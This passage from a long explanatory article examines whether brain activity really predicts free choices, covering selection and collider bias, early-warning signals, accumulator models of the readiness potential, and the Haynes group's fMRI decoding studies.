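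High accuracy still does not show that an event was predictable. As the power becomes rarer, the live information approaches zero at every distance, while the time-locked information one step before the flash stays at 0.5 bits. High accuracy can therefore occur with arbitrarily little predictive information, which is all that Rusconi and Valleriani's argument requires. However, their statement that the walk contains no information about the coming flash is too broad unless it specifies how far ahead the flash is and how rare the power is. Similarly, a signal in a brain recording could be useless for forecasting a press ten seconds ahead and still be useful in the last tenth of a second.

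### Measuring it in real recordings

In the model, the unconditioned information can be calculated in a few lines of algebra because the rules of the walk are known. Rusconi and Valleriani did not calculate it for any brain recording, and they expect this to be difficult. They propose treating each spatial pattern of brain activity as a state, like one of the walker's positions, so that a recording becomes a walk from state to state. Researchers would then have to estimate how likely each state is to follow each other state, and how many earlier states affect the next one. With those estimates, they could calculate the information without aligning the recording to the event. It would be above zero if the activity passed through states sufficient to produce or predict a particular choice.

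This takes a lot of data, recorded both when the event happens and when it doesn't. Rusconi and Valleriani think fMRI, the method used in the best-known button-press studies, is probably unsuitable because the recordings would have to be so long. They consider scalp EEG, electrodes inside the skull and single-cell recordings more promising.

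## When does selecting trials by their outcome create or inflate decoding?

Aligning epochs to a flash or a button press selects trials by how they ended, because it discards every moment that no flash or press followed. Researchers may also leave out wrong answers, movements that people began to prepare and then cancelled, or presses that came too soon. Any of these choices can make brain activity appear to carry information about a decision when it carries none.

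### Two coins and a filter

Suppose that before each trial a person's brain is in state A or state B, with equal probability. The person later presses left or right, also with equal probability and regardless of the state, so nobody could use the state to predict the press. Now suppose that the researcher's software rejects trials with large eye movements. These happen in half of the trials that pair A with right or B with left, and never in the others. Of 400 trials, the researcher keeps 300:

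| State before the press | Press | Trials | Trials kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 100 | 100 |
| A | Right | 100 | 50 |
| B | Left | 100 | 50 |
| B | Right | 100 | 100 |

A classifier that predicts "left" for A and "right" for B is correct in 200 of the 300 kept trials, or 67 percent, but in only half of the full set of 400.

The usual safeguards don't catch this. The kept trials contain 150 left presses and 150 right ones, so unequal labels don't explain the accuracy. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the test trials passed through the same filter as the training trials. Shuffling the labels of the kept trials gives a chance level of 50 percent, so an accuracy of 67 percent looks highly significant. The state does carry about 0.08 bits of information about the press in the kept trials, but only because of the filter.

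### Collider bias

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect, as the state and the press here both affect whether the researcher keeps a trial. Keeping only cases with one value of the collider can make two unrelated variables correlate. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear infections and throat infections occur independently, a patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some other problem.

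Not every filter does this. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give an exact rule for two-valued outcomes, which they state in terms of the odds ratio. In the kept trials, the odds of a left press are 2 to 1 after state A and 1 to 2 after state B, so the odds ratio is 4. In the full set it is 1, meaning no association. When the state also has only two values, their rule amounts to

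odds ratio in kept trials = odds ratio in all trials × (k_AL × k_BR) / (k_AR × k_BL)

where k_AL is the share of trials with state A and a left press that the researcher keeps, and so on. Here the last factor is (1 × 1) / (1/2 × 1/2), or 4.

The factor is 1 whenever the state and the press affect the chance of keeping a trial separately, so that their effects multiply. Suppose each combination of state and press starts with 100 trials, the recording fails in half of all trials with state B, and the researcher separately loses half of all right presses. That leaves 100 left and 50 right presses after state A, and 50 left and 25 right presses after state B, so two-thirds of the presses are left presses after either state. A classifier that always answered "left" would score 67 percent, but its accuracy averaged over the two labels would be 50 percent.

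Event-locking violates this condition. In the three-position random walk, if an analyst keeps only the moments one step before a flash, none of those moments has the walker at the left wall and the next flash on the right.

A mild filter has a small effect, though it may be large enough to matter in a field where accuracies in the fifties count as findings. If the researcher keeps every matching trial (A with left, B with right) and drops some of the others, the best accuracy is:

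| Share of non-matching trials dropped | Share of all trials dropped | Accuracy in the kept trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 52.6% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

Dropping one trial in eight is enough to reach the highest accuracy that Bode and colleagues reported for free choices. This doesn't show that their result arose that way. The table's figures also apply only if the classifier can identify the state perfectly from the recording. If it could do so only three times out of four, a filter that produces 66.7 percent accuracy in the table would produce 58.3 percent.

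Epidemiologists have long argued about how much this bias matters. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, conclude that it is often small but can reverse the direction of an effect. They work through a formula for cases where a hidden factor, such as fatigue, affects both the outcome and the chance of entering the study. If the hidden factor doubles the risk of each, selection can inflate the measured risk ratio by a factor of at most about 1.8. If it quadruples both risks, the limit is 5.2.

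### Cancelled actions

In a button-press experiment, when someone prepares a movement and then cancels it, there is no press to align the data to, so the cancelled movement is left out of the data without anyone deciding to exclude it. Rusconi and Valleriani built this kind of veto into their random walk, but the coin-flip example shows that it can affect decoding even without a random walk.

Suppose the second coin is an urge to press left or right, and the person acts on every urge that matches the state but cancels half of those that don't. Among completed presses, the side can again be decoded from the state with 67 percent accuracy, even though the state was unrelated to which urge arose.

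This filter operates in the person, whereas the eye-movement filter operates in the analysis. Of 200 urges that arise in state A, 100 end in a left press, 50 in a right press and 50 in no press. Someone who saw state A live could correctly say that a left press was twice as likely as a right one. The state therefore helps predict the action but not the urge. A researcher who concluded from the early decoding that the choice began in state A would be wrong, because the state only affected which urges led to a press.

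If people cancelled more often in one state than in the other, but equally often for left and right, leaving out the cancelled trials would not create left-right decoding. It would still hide how often the same brain activity came before no action.

### Correct trials only

In many experiments, a person sees a stimulus, judges what it is and presses the matching button. Researchers often analyse only the correct trials, in which the stimulus and the choice have the same label. A classifier that decodes the stimulus will therefore seem to have decoded the choice.

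The extreme case is a person who guesses. Suppose a picture is too faint for the person to recognise, but a classifier can identify it from activity in the visual cortex 70 percent of the time. The person's guesses are independent of the picture and are correct half the time. The classifier would appear to decode the guess with 70 percent accuracy in the correct trials, because the guess matches the picture in those trials, but with only 50 percent accuracy across all trials.

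If the person is right 80 percent of the time, including the errors no longer solves the problem. If a signal that follows only the picture matches the choice in 70 percent of correct trials, it would match it in 30 percent of errors, for an overall accuracy of 62 percent. The errors have to be analysed separately because only in those trials does the choice differ from what the picture shows.

Robinson, Rich and Woolgar (2022), in *Linking the Brain with Behavior*, did this with MEG recordings from 22 people. A grey square appeared in one of four positions, two on the left and two on the right. The two positions on each side overlapped so much that people often confused them. A coloured cue showed which of two rules to use to choose one of four buttons based on the square's position. The researchers designed the rules so that each wrong button pointed to a particular mistake. One wrong button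 meant that the person had probably confused the square's position with the neighbouring one (a stimulus error), and another that they had applied the wrong rule to the right position (a rule error).

They trained a classifier on correct trials to distinguish the two inner positions from the two outer ones. Each button was equally common for inner and outer positions, so the classifier could not rely on finger movements. They then tested it on error trials. Confusing the square with its neighbour always swaps an inner position for an outer one, or the reverse, so accuracy below 50 percent would mean the activity resembled the position the person had wrongly settled on.

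When correct trials were aligned to the button press, position decoding rose over roughly the last second before the press. The square was on screen for only half a second and the typical response took more than 1.4 seconds, so the square was gone for most of this rise. Decoding accuracy rose in the same way on rule errors, when people had apparently seen the square correctly. On stimulus errors, decoding accuracy fell below chance from about 355 milliseconds before the press. The late activity therefore followed the person's judgement of the position rather than the position itself.

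When the trials were aligned to the appearance of the square, however, the classifier briefly identified the true position from earlier activity, about 335 milliseconds after the square appeared, even on stimulus errors. An analysis of correct trials alone could not have shown this change, because the true and judged positions were always the same on those trials.

Each person made about 79 stimulus errors and 46 rule errors, compared with 437 correct trials, so the evidence on errors is weaker. The same test was inconclusive for the rule, which the classifier could barely decode on either kind of error. Robinson and colleagues also identified each error from the button the person later pressed, and measured the 355 milliseconds back from that press. Their result separates a signal about the choice from a signal about the stimulus, but it doesn't show that someone watching live could have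 predicted the mistake.

### Trials that lasted long enough

To study activity ten seconds before a press, researchers need trials in which the person waited at least ten seconds. Excluding the shorter trials is like losing participants from a long-running health study. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes that loss of participants as another form of collider bias.

Suppose again that the state and the press are independent, but that people press sooner when the two match. Half of the matching trials end within ten seconds, and all the other trials last longer. If the researcher excludes the short trials, 300 of 400 remain, and in 200 of those the state and the press do not match. A classifier trained on these trials will answer "right" for state A and "left" for state B, and will be correct 67 percent of the time. Reversing the relationship doesn't change the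 accuracy, so the researcher may never notice the reversal.

Some analysts include, at each time point, every trial that reaches back that far. The accuracy ten seconds before the press then comes from a different set of trials than the accuracy two seconds before it, so the curve can rise or fall because the mix of trials changes. Neither problem creates left-right decoding if waiting time depends on the state alone or affects left and right presses equally.

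### Ecosystems that collapsed by chance

Ecologists had the same problem when they looked for signs that a lake or a coral reef was about to collapse. In theory, a population nearing a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its numbers should vary more widely (higher variance) and each count should be more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation). Researchers can rarely experiment on whole ecosystems, so they have often tested these warning signals on historical records of collapses.

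In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) asked what such records would look like if the collapses had happened purely by chance. They simulated a population in constant conditions. With the settings in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations*, an entry in Boettiger's online notebook, births and deaths balance at about 500 individuals, and the population normally stays near that number. They also balance at about 250, but below that, deaths outnumber births and the population dies out. An unlucky run of deaths can take the population below 250 even though the ecosystem has not become more fragile.

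Boettiger and Hastings selected only the histories that collapsed from a set of 20,000 simulated ones. They measured the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window before each collapse, and summarised the trend with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Both signals tended to rise before the collapses, and more than in simulated histories chosen without regard to collapse. An ecologist with records of only the collapses would have concluded that the ecosystems were approaching a tipping point.

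The prosecutor's fallacy in the title is confusing the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Suppose one innocent person in 10,000 would match a DNA sample. If the police found the suspect by searching a database of a million people, about 100 innocent people would match, so the match alone is weak evidence of guilt. Similarly, a warning signal may be common among collapses even if a collapse isn't likely when the signal appears.

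The ecologist John Drake argued that if the pattern comes before chance collapses, perhaps it could be used to forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) by simulating a quantity that always drifts back toward a single stable value, so it has no other state to collapse into. When they kept only the runs that strayed unusually far from that value, the same rising signals appeared, so the pattern accompanies any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows.

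Part of Drake's idea still holds under their explanation. Large excursions are rare, but they happen quickly once they start, because a slow one would probably drift back. The selected runs therefore consist mostly of steps in one direction, as though something were pulling them. Any warning appears only once the excursion is under way. It might help someone who could react in that time, but it would not show that the system had been at higher risk beforehand.

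### Predicting a birth from medical records

Medical researchers often compare patients who developed a disease with people who did not, using records from a fixed period before the diagnosis. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Temporal bias in case-control design* that a doctor cannot identify this period in advance, because nobody knows that a patient is three months from a diagnosis until the diagnosis is made.

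Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with childbirth, where the time course is well known. From US insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 of similar age and location who did not give birth that year. They trained models on one month of records from three months before each birth, or before a matched date for the other women. The models did well on new records chosen in the same way, but they performed much worse when used to predict from everyone's January records who would give birth that year.

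Most of the new errors were missed births. A woman who gives birth in November is usually not yet pregnant in January, so her January records contain none of the signs the models had learned to use, and the models misclassified her with high confidence. A neural network beat a simpler statistical model on the records aligned to the birth but did worse on the January records. Models trained on January records performed better on them, though not as well as the original models had seemed to perform on the birth-aligned records.

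Measuring patients at the time of the outcome can also inflate a medical association. A large study measured lipoprotein(a), a protein in the blood, when patients arrived at hospital with a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated how each patient's level might have risen before the attack and sampled it at a random point in that period instead. With gradual rises, the association with heart attacks shrank to between 17 and 64 percent of its reported size. These figures depend on the assumed rise, and the association would have kept nearly its full size if the level had jumped very early and stayed high. In the hospital records of 7,128 patients with repeated tests, however, the level varied considerably within the same person.

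The choice of period may also explain a failed replication. One study found that people who consumed the most olive oil over the previous year had fewer heart attacks, but a second study that looked back two years did not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with data from a long-running study of nurses. The protective effect appeared with a one-year period, but with a two-year period, only 41 percent of the simulated studies found a significant effect.

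### When alignment does no harm

Aligning trials to a moment doesn't create decoding if something outside the person sets that moment, independently of the person's state and coming choice, and the researcher keeps trials regardless of how they end. An experimenter who shows a stimulus after a random delay meets the first condition. If the second is also met, the activity just before the stimulus is an ordinary sample of what the brain was doing, and predicting the later choice from it is the same problem as predicting the choice live.

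Such activity can carry information about a choice. de Lange, Rahnev and colleagues (2013), in *Prestimulus Oscillatory Activity over Motor Cortex Reflects Perceptual Expectations*, recorded MEG from 19 people who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and answered with the left or right hand. On a third of the trials, the word "neutral" appeared beforehand and did not indicate the direction. Even on these trials, the balance of activity between the left and right motor cortex differed depending on which answer the person later gave, starting 250 milliseconds before the dots appeared.

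Part of this difference came from the previous trial. People tended to repeat their last answer, especially when the motion was hard to see, and the activity before the dots was also biased toward that answer. Since de Lange and colleagues aligned the trials to the dots, the alignment cannot have produced the difference. But they compared averages and didn't predict individual answers, so their result doesn't show how often an observer predicting answers in real time would have been right.

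Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, used the same kind of alignment and found no information about the choice. They recorded neurons in the premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements, while two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or more green squares and reached for the matching target. The checkerboard appeared after a random delay. Across 51 recording sessions, decoding the reach direction from activity before the checkerboard appeared was 50.08 percent accurate, and accuracy exceeded the shuffled-data control in only one session.

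The same activity did predict how quickly the monkeys would respond. The difficulty of the checkerboard alone explained 6.3 percent of the variation in reaction time, and adding the earlier activity raised this to about 13.5 percent. Noisy recordings alone therefore don't explain the failure to predict the choice. Part of the variation again came from the previous trial, since the monkeys were slower after a mistake and their activity before the next checkerboard was different.

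Researchers can still bias a stimulus-locked analysis by selecting trials afterwards. Boucher and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also grouped trials by reaction time and tried to decode the choice within each group. Activity before the checkerboard was related to reaction time, so this grouping could have linked that activity to the choice if a given state had sped up reaches to one side and slowed reaches to the other. Within the groups, decoding accuracy before the checkerboard remained at chance.

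## If early activity does carry information, has the decision been made?

In the experiment by de Lange and colleagues, activity in the motor cortex was related to people's answers about dots that had not yet appeared. People could not have judged dots they had not seen, so activity can carry information about a choice before the person has made it. A small change to the random walk shows how this can happen.

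### A walker whose buttons always work

Suppose the power is always on, so that the first wall the walker reaches determines which light flashes. Number the positions from 0 at the left wall to n+1 at the right wall, and let h(i) be the probability that a walker at position i reaches the left wall first. At the left wall h is 1, and at the right wall it is 0. Anywhere in between, the walker is equally likely to step either way, so h(i) is the average of its two neighbours:

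h(i) = 1/2 × h(i−1) + 1/2 × h(i+1)

Only a straight line from 1 down to 0 satisfies this at every position:

h(i) = 1 − i/(n+1)

In a room with nine positions between the walls, a walker at position 3 reaches the left wall first 70 percent of the time. Someone watching live could therefore bet on the left light and win that often, without knowing when the walk will end.

But the outcome is still undecided. The next step is a fair coin toss, which changes the probability to 80 or 60 percent. From position 3, the walk lasts another 21 steps on average. Even a walker right next to the left wall ends at the right wall one time in ten.

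We can't find the moment of decision by waiting for the forecast to become strong enough, either. A second walker could start in the middle of the same room, toss a coin to choose a wall, and then lean toward that wall at every step by exactly as much as the drunkard seemed to lean toward the bar once the observer had discarded the other walks. If it chose the left wall, for example, it would step left from position 3 with probability 4/7. Every possible path would then have the same probability for both walkers, so we couldn't tell from any record of positions whether a walker had decided at the start, like the second one, or only on reaching a wall, like the drunkard.

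Interfering with the walkers would tell them apart. If someone moved both to position 9, next to the right wall, the first would end at the right wall nine times out of ten. If the second had chosen left, it would walk all the way back to the left wall.

### A threshold and a leak

The classic interpretation of the readiness potential is that the brain has decided to move by the time the drift begins. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the decision comes much later. In their model, a leaky stochastic accumulator, a quantity x stands for activity in the brain's movement areas, and a movement follows when x reaches a threshold. In each small time step Δt, x changes by

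Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The constant I, a steady push toward the threshold, represents the person's knowledge that they are supposed to press before too long. The leak, k, removes a fixed proportion of x per second, so the effect of any fluctuation fades. The noise, ξ, is a new random number at every step, and c sets its size. The researchers used I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298.

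Without noise, x would rise from 0 and level off at I/k, or 0.22, and the person would never move. The noise typically shifts x by about 0.1 in either direction, enough to carry it over the threshold eventually. The leak gives x a memory of about two seconds (1/k), which corresponds to the walker's relaxation time.

Above 0.22, the leak is stronger than the push, so x falls on average when it is just below the threshold. It often crosses anyway, because the noise is large compared with the distance left. By a rough calculation with these settings, x has a little under a 50% chance of reaching the threshold within half a second if it starts at 0.25, but only about a 1% chance if it starts at 0.1. The level of x therefore helps predict a movement even though the movement is not yet certain.

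Schurger and colleagues suggest using the word "decision" only for the crossing, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the button press. They compare it to tipping the first domino in a row, after which the rest will fall unless someone quickly takes one away.

### Why the average looks like a ramp

To imitate a readiness potential, the researchers simulated 1,000 trials, aligned them to the moment x crossed the threshold, and averaged x over the time before it. Like the walker's average position, the average of x forms a gradual curve, even though x wanders up and down in each trial. Every trial ends at the threshold, but several seconds earlier x could have been at almost any of its usual levels. The readiness potential is a negative voltage, so the curve has to be turned upside down for comparison, and it then closely resembles the real one.

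They chose the settings by matching how long people waited before pressing, then used the same settings to predict the readiness potential. The prediction accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the curve averaged across 14 people, from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press. This is better evidence than a curve fitted directly to the brain data would be.

If the model is right, the start of the ramp doesn't mark any event in the brain. A similar rise at another time might have faded without a movement. An analysis of only the activity before movements would miss it, but researchers can look for such rises by including periods of no movement for comparison. Schurger and colleagues also used the model to explain why the readiness potential has worked poorly in brain–computer interfaces that monitor a person continuously. If x often approaches the threshold without crossing it,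 such a device will give many false alarms.

### Interrupting people with a click

The model predicts that if someone who is not about to move suddenly has to press a button, they will respond faster when x happens to be near the threshold already.

To test this, the researchers asked people to watch a dot circling a clock face and press a button whenever they liked after its first turn. In 150 further trials per person, a click could sound at a random moment, and people had to press as fast as they could when they heard it. The researchers compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. Before fast responses, the voltage drifted slowly negative, starting well before the click. In the 13 people analysed, the voltage over the last half second before the click was significantly more negative when the response was fast than when it was slow.

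Participants couldn't predict the click, so the drift can't have been preparation for responding to it. Some might have been about to press anyway when the click came, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when that happened and excluded those trials, about 4 percent. Fast responses also didn't come later in the trial, when people might have been more ready to move.

Schurger and colleagues conclude that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, but say that their study does not prove it. Their model also applies only to arbitrary choices, such as when to press a button. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* argues that deliberate choices are driven by the values of the options, not by random fluctuations, so the model predicts no readiness potential before such choices.

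### Noise with a memory

In the 2012 model, the noise at each step is unrelated to the noise before it. Real brain activity changes more slowly, so each moment resembles the last. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, gave the model autocorrelated noise. The power of this noise at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β = 0 gives the uncorrelated noise of the 2012 model. The best fit had β = 1.4, close to the average of 1.34 that he measured in people's EEG.

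He also asked whether the readiness potential reflects the accumulator's output (x) or its input (the noise). The two possibilities predict opposite effects of a long wait. A long wait usually means that x climbed slowly, so it was already fairly high a second before the crossing. If the readiness potential reflects x, it should therefore be larger early on than after a short wait. But a long wait also means that the input was weak, so if the readiness potential reflects the input, it should be smaller, as it was in the 2012 recordings.

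The new model also made a prediction about when people first feel the urge to press. Schurger added a lower "warning" threshold and assumed that the time between the two crossings influences when people report the urge. After a long wait, x tends to rise more slowly between the thresholds, so people should report feeling the urge earlier relative to the press. This held in 13 of 14 cases, but the correlation across all trials was only −0.116, which explains about 1 percent of the variation.

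Autocorrelated noise should make a movement easier to predict further ahead, because recent input gives information about later input. The decision would still happen at the threshold, so, as with the sluggish walker, earlier decoding could result from slower activity rather than an earlier decision.

### What makes the accumulator predictable?

Rusconi and Valleriani say that predictions are "intrinsically possible" in the accumulator model, unlike in their own, because the accumulator's drift ensures that a decision will eventually come.

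Drift is only part of the explanation, because the position of the walker whose buttons always work predicts the outcome without any drift. The accumulator's push, I, is the same at every moment of every trial, so it can't by itself distinguish the second before a press from any other. An observer can predict the press because x is near the threshold and reaching the threshold always starts a movement. If a crossing started a movement only one time in a thousand, at random, x would be almost as useless for forecasting as the original walker's position.

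The two models also concern different choices. The walker's position is about which light will flash, while the accumulator has a single threshold and models only when to move.

### An early decision that fits the same data

*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) argues that the evidence for the accumulator is weaker than many summaries suggest. Nobody has measured the fluctuations of x on single trials. Researchers infer them from a model that fits averages, and other models might fit the same averages.

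They offer one, the linear ballistic accumulator, which psychologists originally developed for decisions about what people see. At the start of each trial, the model draws a random starting point and a random speed. Activity then rises in a straight line to the threshold with no further noise, so the time of the movement is fixed once the trial begins. If the threshold is 6,000, the starting point 2,000 and the speed 1 unit per millisecond, the movement will come after 4 seconds.

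This early-decision model also reproduces the spread of waiting times and fits the readiness potential well. It predicts the result of the click experiment too, because activity that has risen further is closer to the threshold when the click sounds. That result therefore supports the idea of a threshold, but it doesn't show that random fluctuations carry activity to that threshold.

| Model | Can earlier activity predict the event? | What settles the outcome? |
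|---|---|---|
| Random walker, power rarely on | Hardly at all | Being at a wall when the power comes on |
| Random walker, power always on | Yes | Reaching a wall |
| Leaky stochastic accumulator | Yes, better near the threshold | Crossing the threshold |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | Yes, from the start of the trial | The random draw at the start |

Bogler and colleagues also object that summaries of the 2012 model describe the noise as the main cause of movement and overlook the constant push. On average over 10,000 simulated trials, the push had contributed 0.7 units and the noise 0 by the time x crossed the threshold. More than half of the simulated movements came within 5 seconds, before x had levelled off, so the push does not first bring x close to the threshold and then leave the rest to the noise. Bogler and colleagues compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door,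 and the noise to a weak person whose slight rattle finally opens it.

The comparison of totals is less damaging than it looks, because the noise is as often negative as positive, so its average contribution had to be about zero however much it mattered. In this model the push explains why people move at all, but Bogler and colleagues agree that the noise explains all the differences in waiting time between trials.

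The push matters even more in the 2018 version. With those settings, x would level off at 0.167 without any noise, above the threshold of 0.1256, so a press is certain from the start of the trial and only its timing is open. This describes the experiment reasonably well, since the participants had agreed to press in every trial, but agreeing to press at some point did not commit them to pressing at any particular moment.

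Evidence from animals is mixed. Supporters of the accumulator cite an experiment in which rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons predicted how long a rat would wait, but Bogler and colleagues point out that they mostly did so around the start of the trial, which fits an early decision better than an accumulator. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across the cortex predicted lever pulls 3 to 5 seconds ahead and had structure beyond random activity, which challenges the idea that early activity is only random fluctuation. But this doesn't show that the mouse had already decided when the prediction became possible.

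The accumulator model has also failed at least one test. People start movements more often while breathing out, so if the readiness potential reflects a process that influences when they move, the potential should vary with their breathing. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* found no such variation.

The "random" noise in the model may stand for events that are truly undetermined, or for events whose causes researchers haven't measured. In the second case, earlier brain activity might already fix when x will cross the threshold, even if researchers couldn't tell this from x alone. Bogler and colleagues say that it may be very hard to determine by experiment which case is true. They claim only that the debate between early and late decisions is "still not settled", not that the early-decision model is correct.

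### Asking people whether they were preparing

In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tried to separate the models by asking people what they were doing before they moved. The 24 participants waited about 3 seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On some trials, a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to stop themselves from pressing and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it.

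Sometimes people couldn't stop in time. The researchers grouped presses within 200 milliseconds of the tone separately, because those movements were probably already under way. An earlier study had asked people to press if they were already preparing when interrupted, so it couldn't distinguish movements they could still stop from those they couldn't.

The researchers analysed the EEG of the 20 people who showed a readiness potential. In the last quarter second before the tone, the voltage was no more negative when people said they had been preparing than when they said they had not. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. However, there was a clear readiness potential before the presses that people failed to stop. When the researchers added those trials to the "preparing" group, a difference appeared. Mixing trials in this way could explain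 why earlier studies linked the readiness potential to awareness of preparing.

People reported preparing more often when the tone came later in the trial, which suggests they were not answering at random. Another signal, the strength of 12 to 20 hertz rhythms over the motor cortex, was weaker before the tone when they reported preparing. The difference was significant in one statistical test, but a second test was inconclusive.

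Gavenas and colleagues then simulated the experiment. In the classic model and the ballistic model, activity before the tone differed between "preparing" and "not preparing" trials, unlike in the data. Only the 2012 accumulator matched the data, and only if people based their answers on whether x rose or fell just after the tone, rather than on its level when the tone sounded. The 2018 version with autocorrelated noise did not match, and the researchers also did not find the relationship between waiting time and the readiness potential that had supported it.

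This favours a late decision, but that conclusion depends on how people produce their answers. When the researchers assumed that the answers were unrelated to the readiness potential, every model fitted the data. The preferred version also predicts a voltage difference just after the tone. The researchers did not see one, perhaps because the brain's response to the tone hid it.

The result is also weaker evidence against Libet than against the classic model as the researchers simulated it. Their simulation assumes that people can report preparing as soon as the brain has decided. Libet claimed that the brain starts preparing before people are aware of it, so he would have expected an early readiness potential that they could not report.

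## Do the studies that decoded free choices seconds ahead show prediction?

The click and tone experiments concerned the last second or two before a movement. In three brain-imaging studies, John-Dylan Haynes's research group in Germany decoded free choices several seconds before people reported making them. A 2008 press release on the science news service idw announced that brain activity predicts a person's decision up to 7 seconds ahead. In the same release, the researchers warned that they did not yet know whether people could still reverse a decision after the brain had prepared it.

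### The three experiments

The earliest study, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. As in the later study by Bode and colleagues, people pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge and used changing letters on a screen to report when they had decided. In 88.6 percent of trials, they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

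The researchers wanted people who pressed both buttons about equally often, but telling them to do so would have made them keep count. So they tested 36 volunteers beforehand and scanned 14 who split their presses no more unevenly than 65 to 35 without being told to. They later excluded two of the 14, one for favouring the right button and one for often failing to report a recent letter.

A classifier analyzed one small ball of brain tissue at a time, across most of the brain. It could tell upcoming left presses from right ones with about 60 percent accuracy in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in a region of the parietal cortex further back. The overall level of activity in these regions was the same before left and right presses, so the information was in the fine pattern of activity.

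Blood flow lags brain activity by a few seconds. The blood-flow signal became informative 7 seconds before the reported decision, so the researchers reasonably concluded that the activity behind it came earlier, up to 10 seconds before the decision.

Bode and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner, which gave finer images but covered only the frontopolar cortex. In a study published in 2013, Soon and others in the group replaced the choice of button with a choice between adding and subtracting the next two numbers to appear. The possible answers then came up in random positions, so the choice did not determine which finger people used. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) describes all three studies with their full methods.

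| | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Left or right | Left or right | Add or subtract |
| People scanned | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| People analysed | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| Typical time per choice | 21.6 s from trial start | 29.7 s between choices | 17.8 s from trial start |
| Best accuracy before the decision | About 60% | 57% | 59.5% |
| Earliest informative signal | 7 s before | 7.5 s before | 4 s before |
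| Allowing for blood flow | Up to 10 s | Up to 10 s | About 7 s |

The studies agree less closely than they appear to in the table. Bode and colleagues found their informative region in the left frontopolar cortex, whereas the main frontopolar region in the 2008 study was on the right. They attribute part of this difference to gaps in their images. Each figure is also the best from many locations, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to make the figure too high. The first two studies corrected their significance tests for the number of locations, but the researchers used a strict threshold without this correction for the add-or-subtract result.

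### Sixty percent of what?

Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, write that researchers could predict future decisions with a probability of 55 to 60 percent. The classifiers did not sort single presses, so this figure doesn't show that someone watching the scanner could predict the next press correctly that often.

Each person completed ten five-minute scanning runs, making about ten choices in each. For every run, the researchers estimated one typical pattern for left presses and one for right presses at each time point. They trained and tested the classifier on these combined patterns, so an accuracy of 60 percent means it labelled 60 percent of those patterns correctly.

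Combining about five presses removes much of the noise, so a single press would be harder to classify. By a rough calculation, if the noise is independent from press to press, 60 percent accuracy for a combined pattern corresponds to about 54 or 55 percent for one press. The 0.014 bits calculated earlier from Bode and colleagues' 57 percent is also per combined pattern, and a single press would give less information.

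The researchers could build these patterns only after the run, once they knew when each press had occurred and which presses to group together. This is a valid way to test whether a region carries information about the choice. But a live observer would know neither the timing nor the grouping, so the published accuracies do not measure how well anyone could forecast a choice.

### Does the time-locking objection apply?

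Rusconi and Valleriani aimed their random-walk argument at these three studies. The argument can explain the results only if a slow brain state is related to the choice and has a relaxation time of several seconds. For example, a person might switch between a left mood and a right mood about every ten seconds on average, and always press the button that matches the current mood. The relaxation time would then be five seconds, and the mood seven seconds before a press would match the button 62 percent of the time, even though the person had not yet decided anything.

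In this example, though, the early activity also gives a live observer some information. If presses come at random moments, on average 25 seconds apart, the next press will match the present mood about 58 percent of the time. If they came 250 seconds apart, this would fall to 51 percent, while the time-locked figure would stay at 62. Rusconi and Valleriani's walker carried no information about the next flash because the average wait for a flash was far longer than the walker's relaxation time. People in these experiments pressed often enough that a slow state could help predict the side of the next press, whenever it came.

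The mood example also fails to match the frontopolar data in one respect. A mood that determines the press is most informative at the press and remains informative for a few seconds afterwards, so with the blood-flow delay, accuracy should peak a few seconds after the press. It did in the motor cortex, but in the frontopolar cortex Bode and colleagues found no information about the choice in any period after the decision. In the 2008 study, accuracy in one frontopolar region had already peaked at the earliest time point. The simple random walk does not produce such a curve, but a slow state could if the information moved to another region before the press or if the state ended before the press.

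Someone choosing between buttons might rest more weight on one hand for a while, and a classifier could pick that up. This can't explain the results of the arithmetic study, because the finger people used to respond was unrelated to whether they chose to add or subtract. A passing inclination towards adding or subtracting could still explain them.

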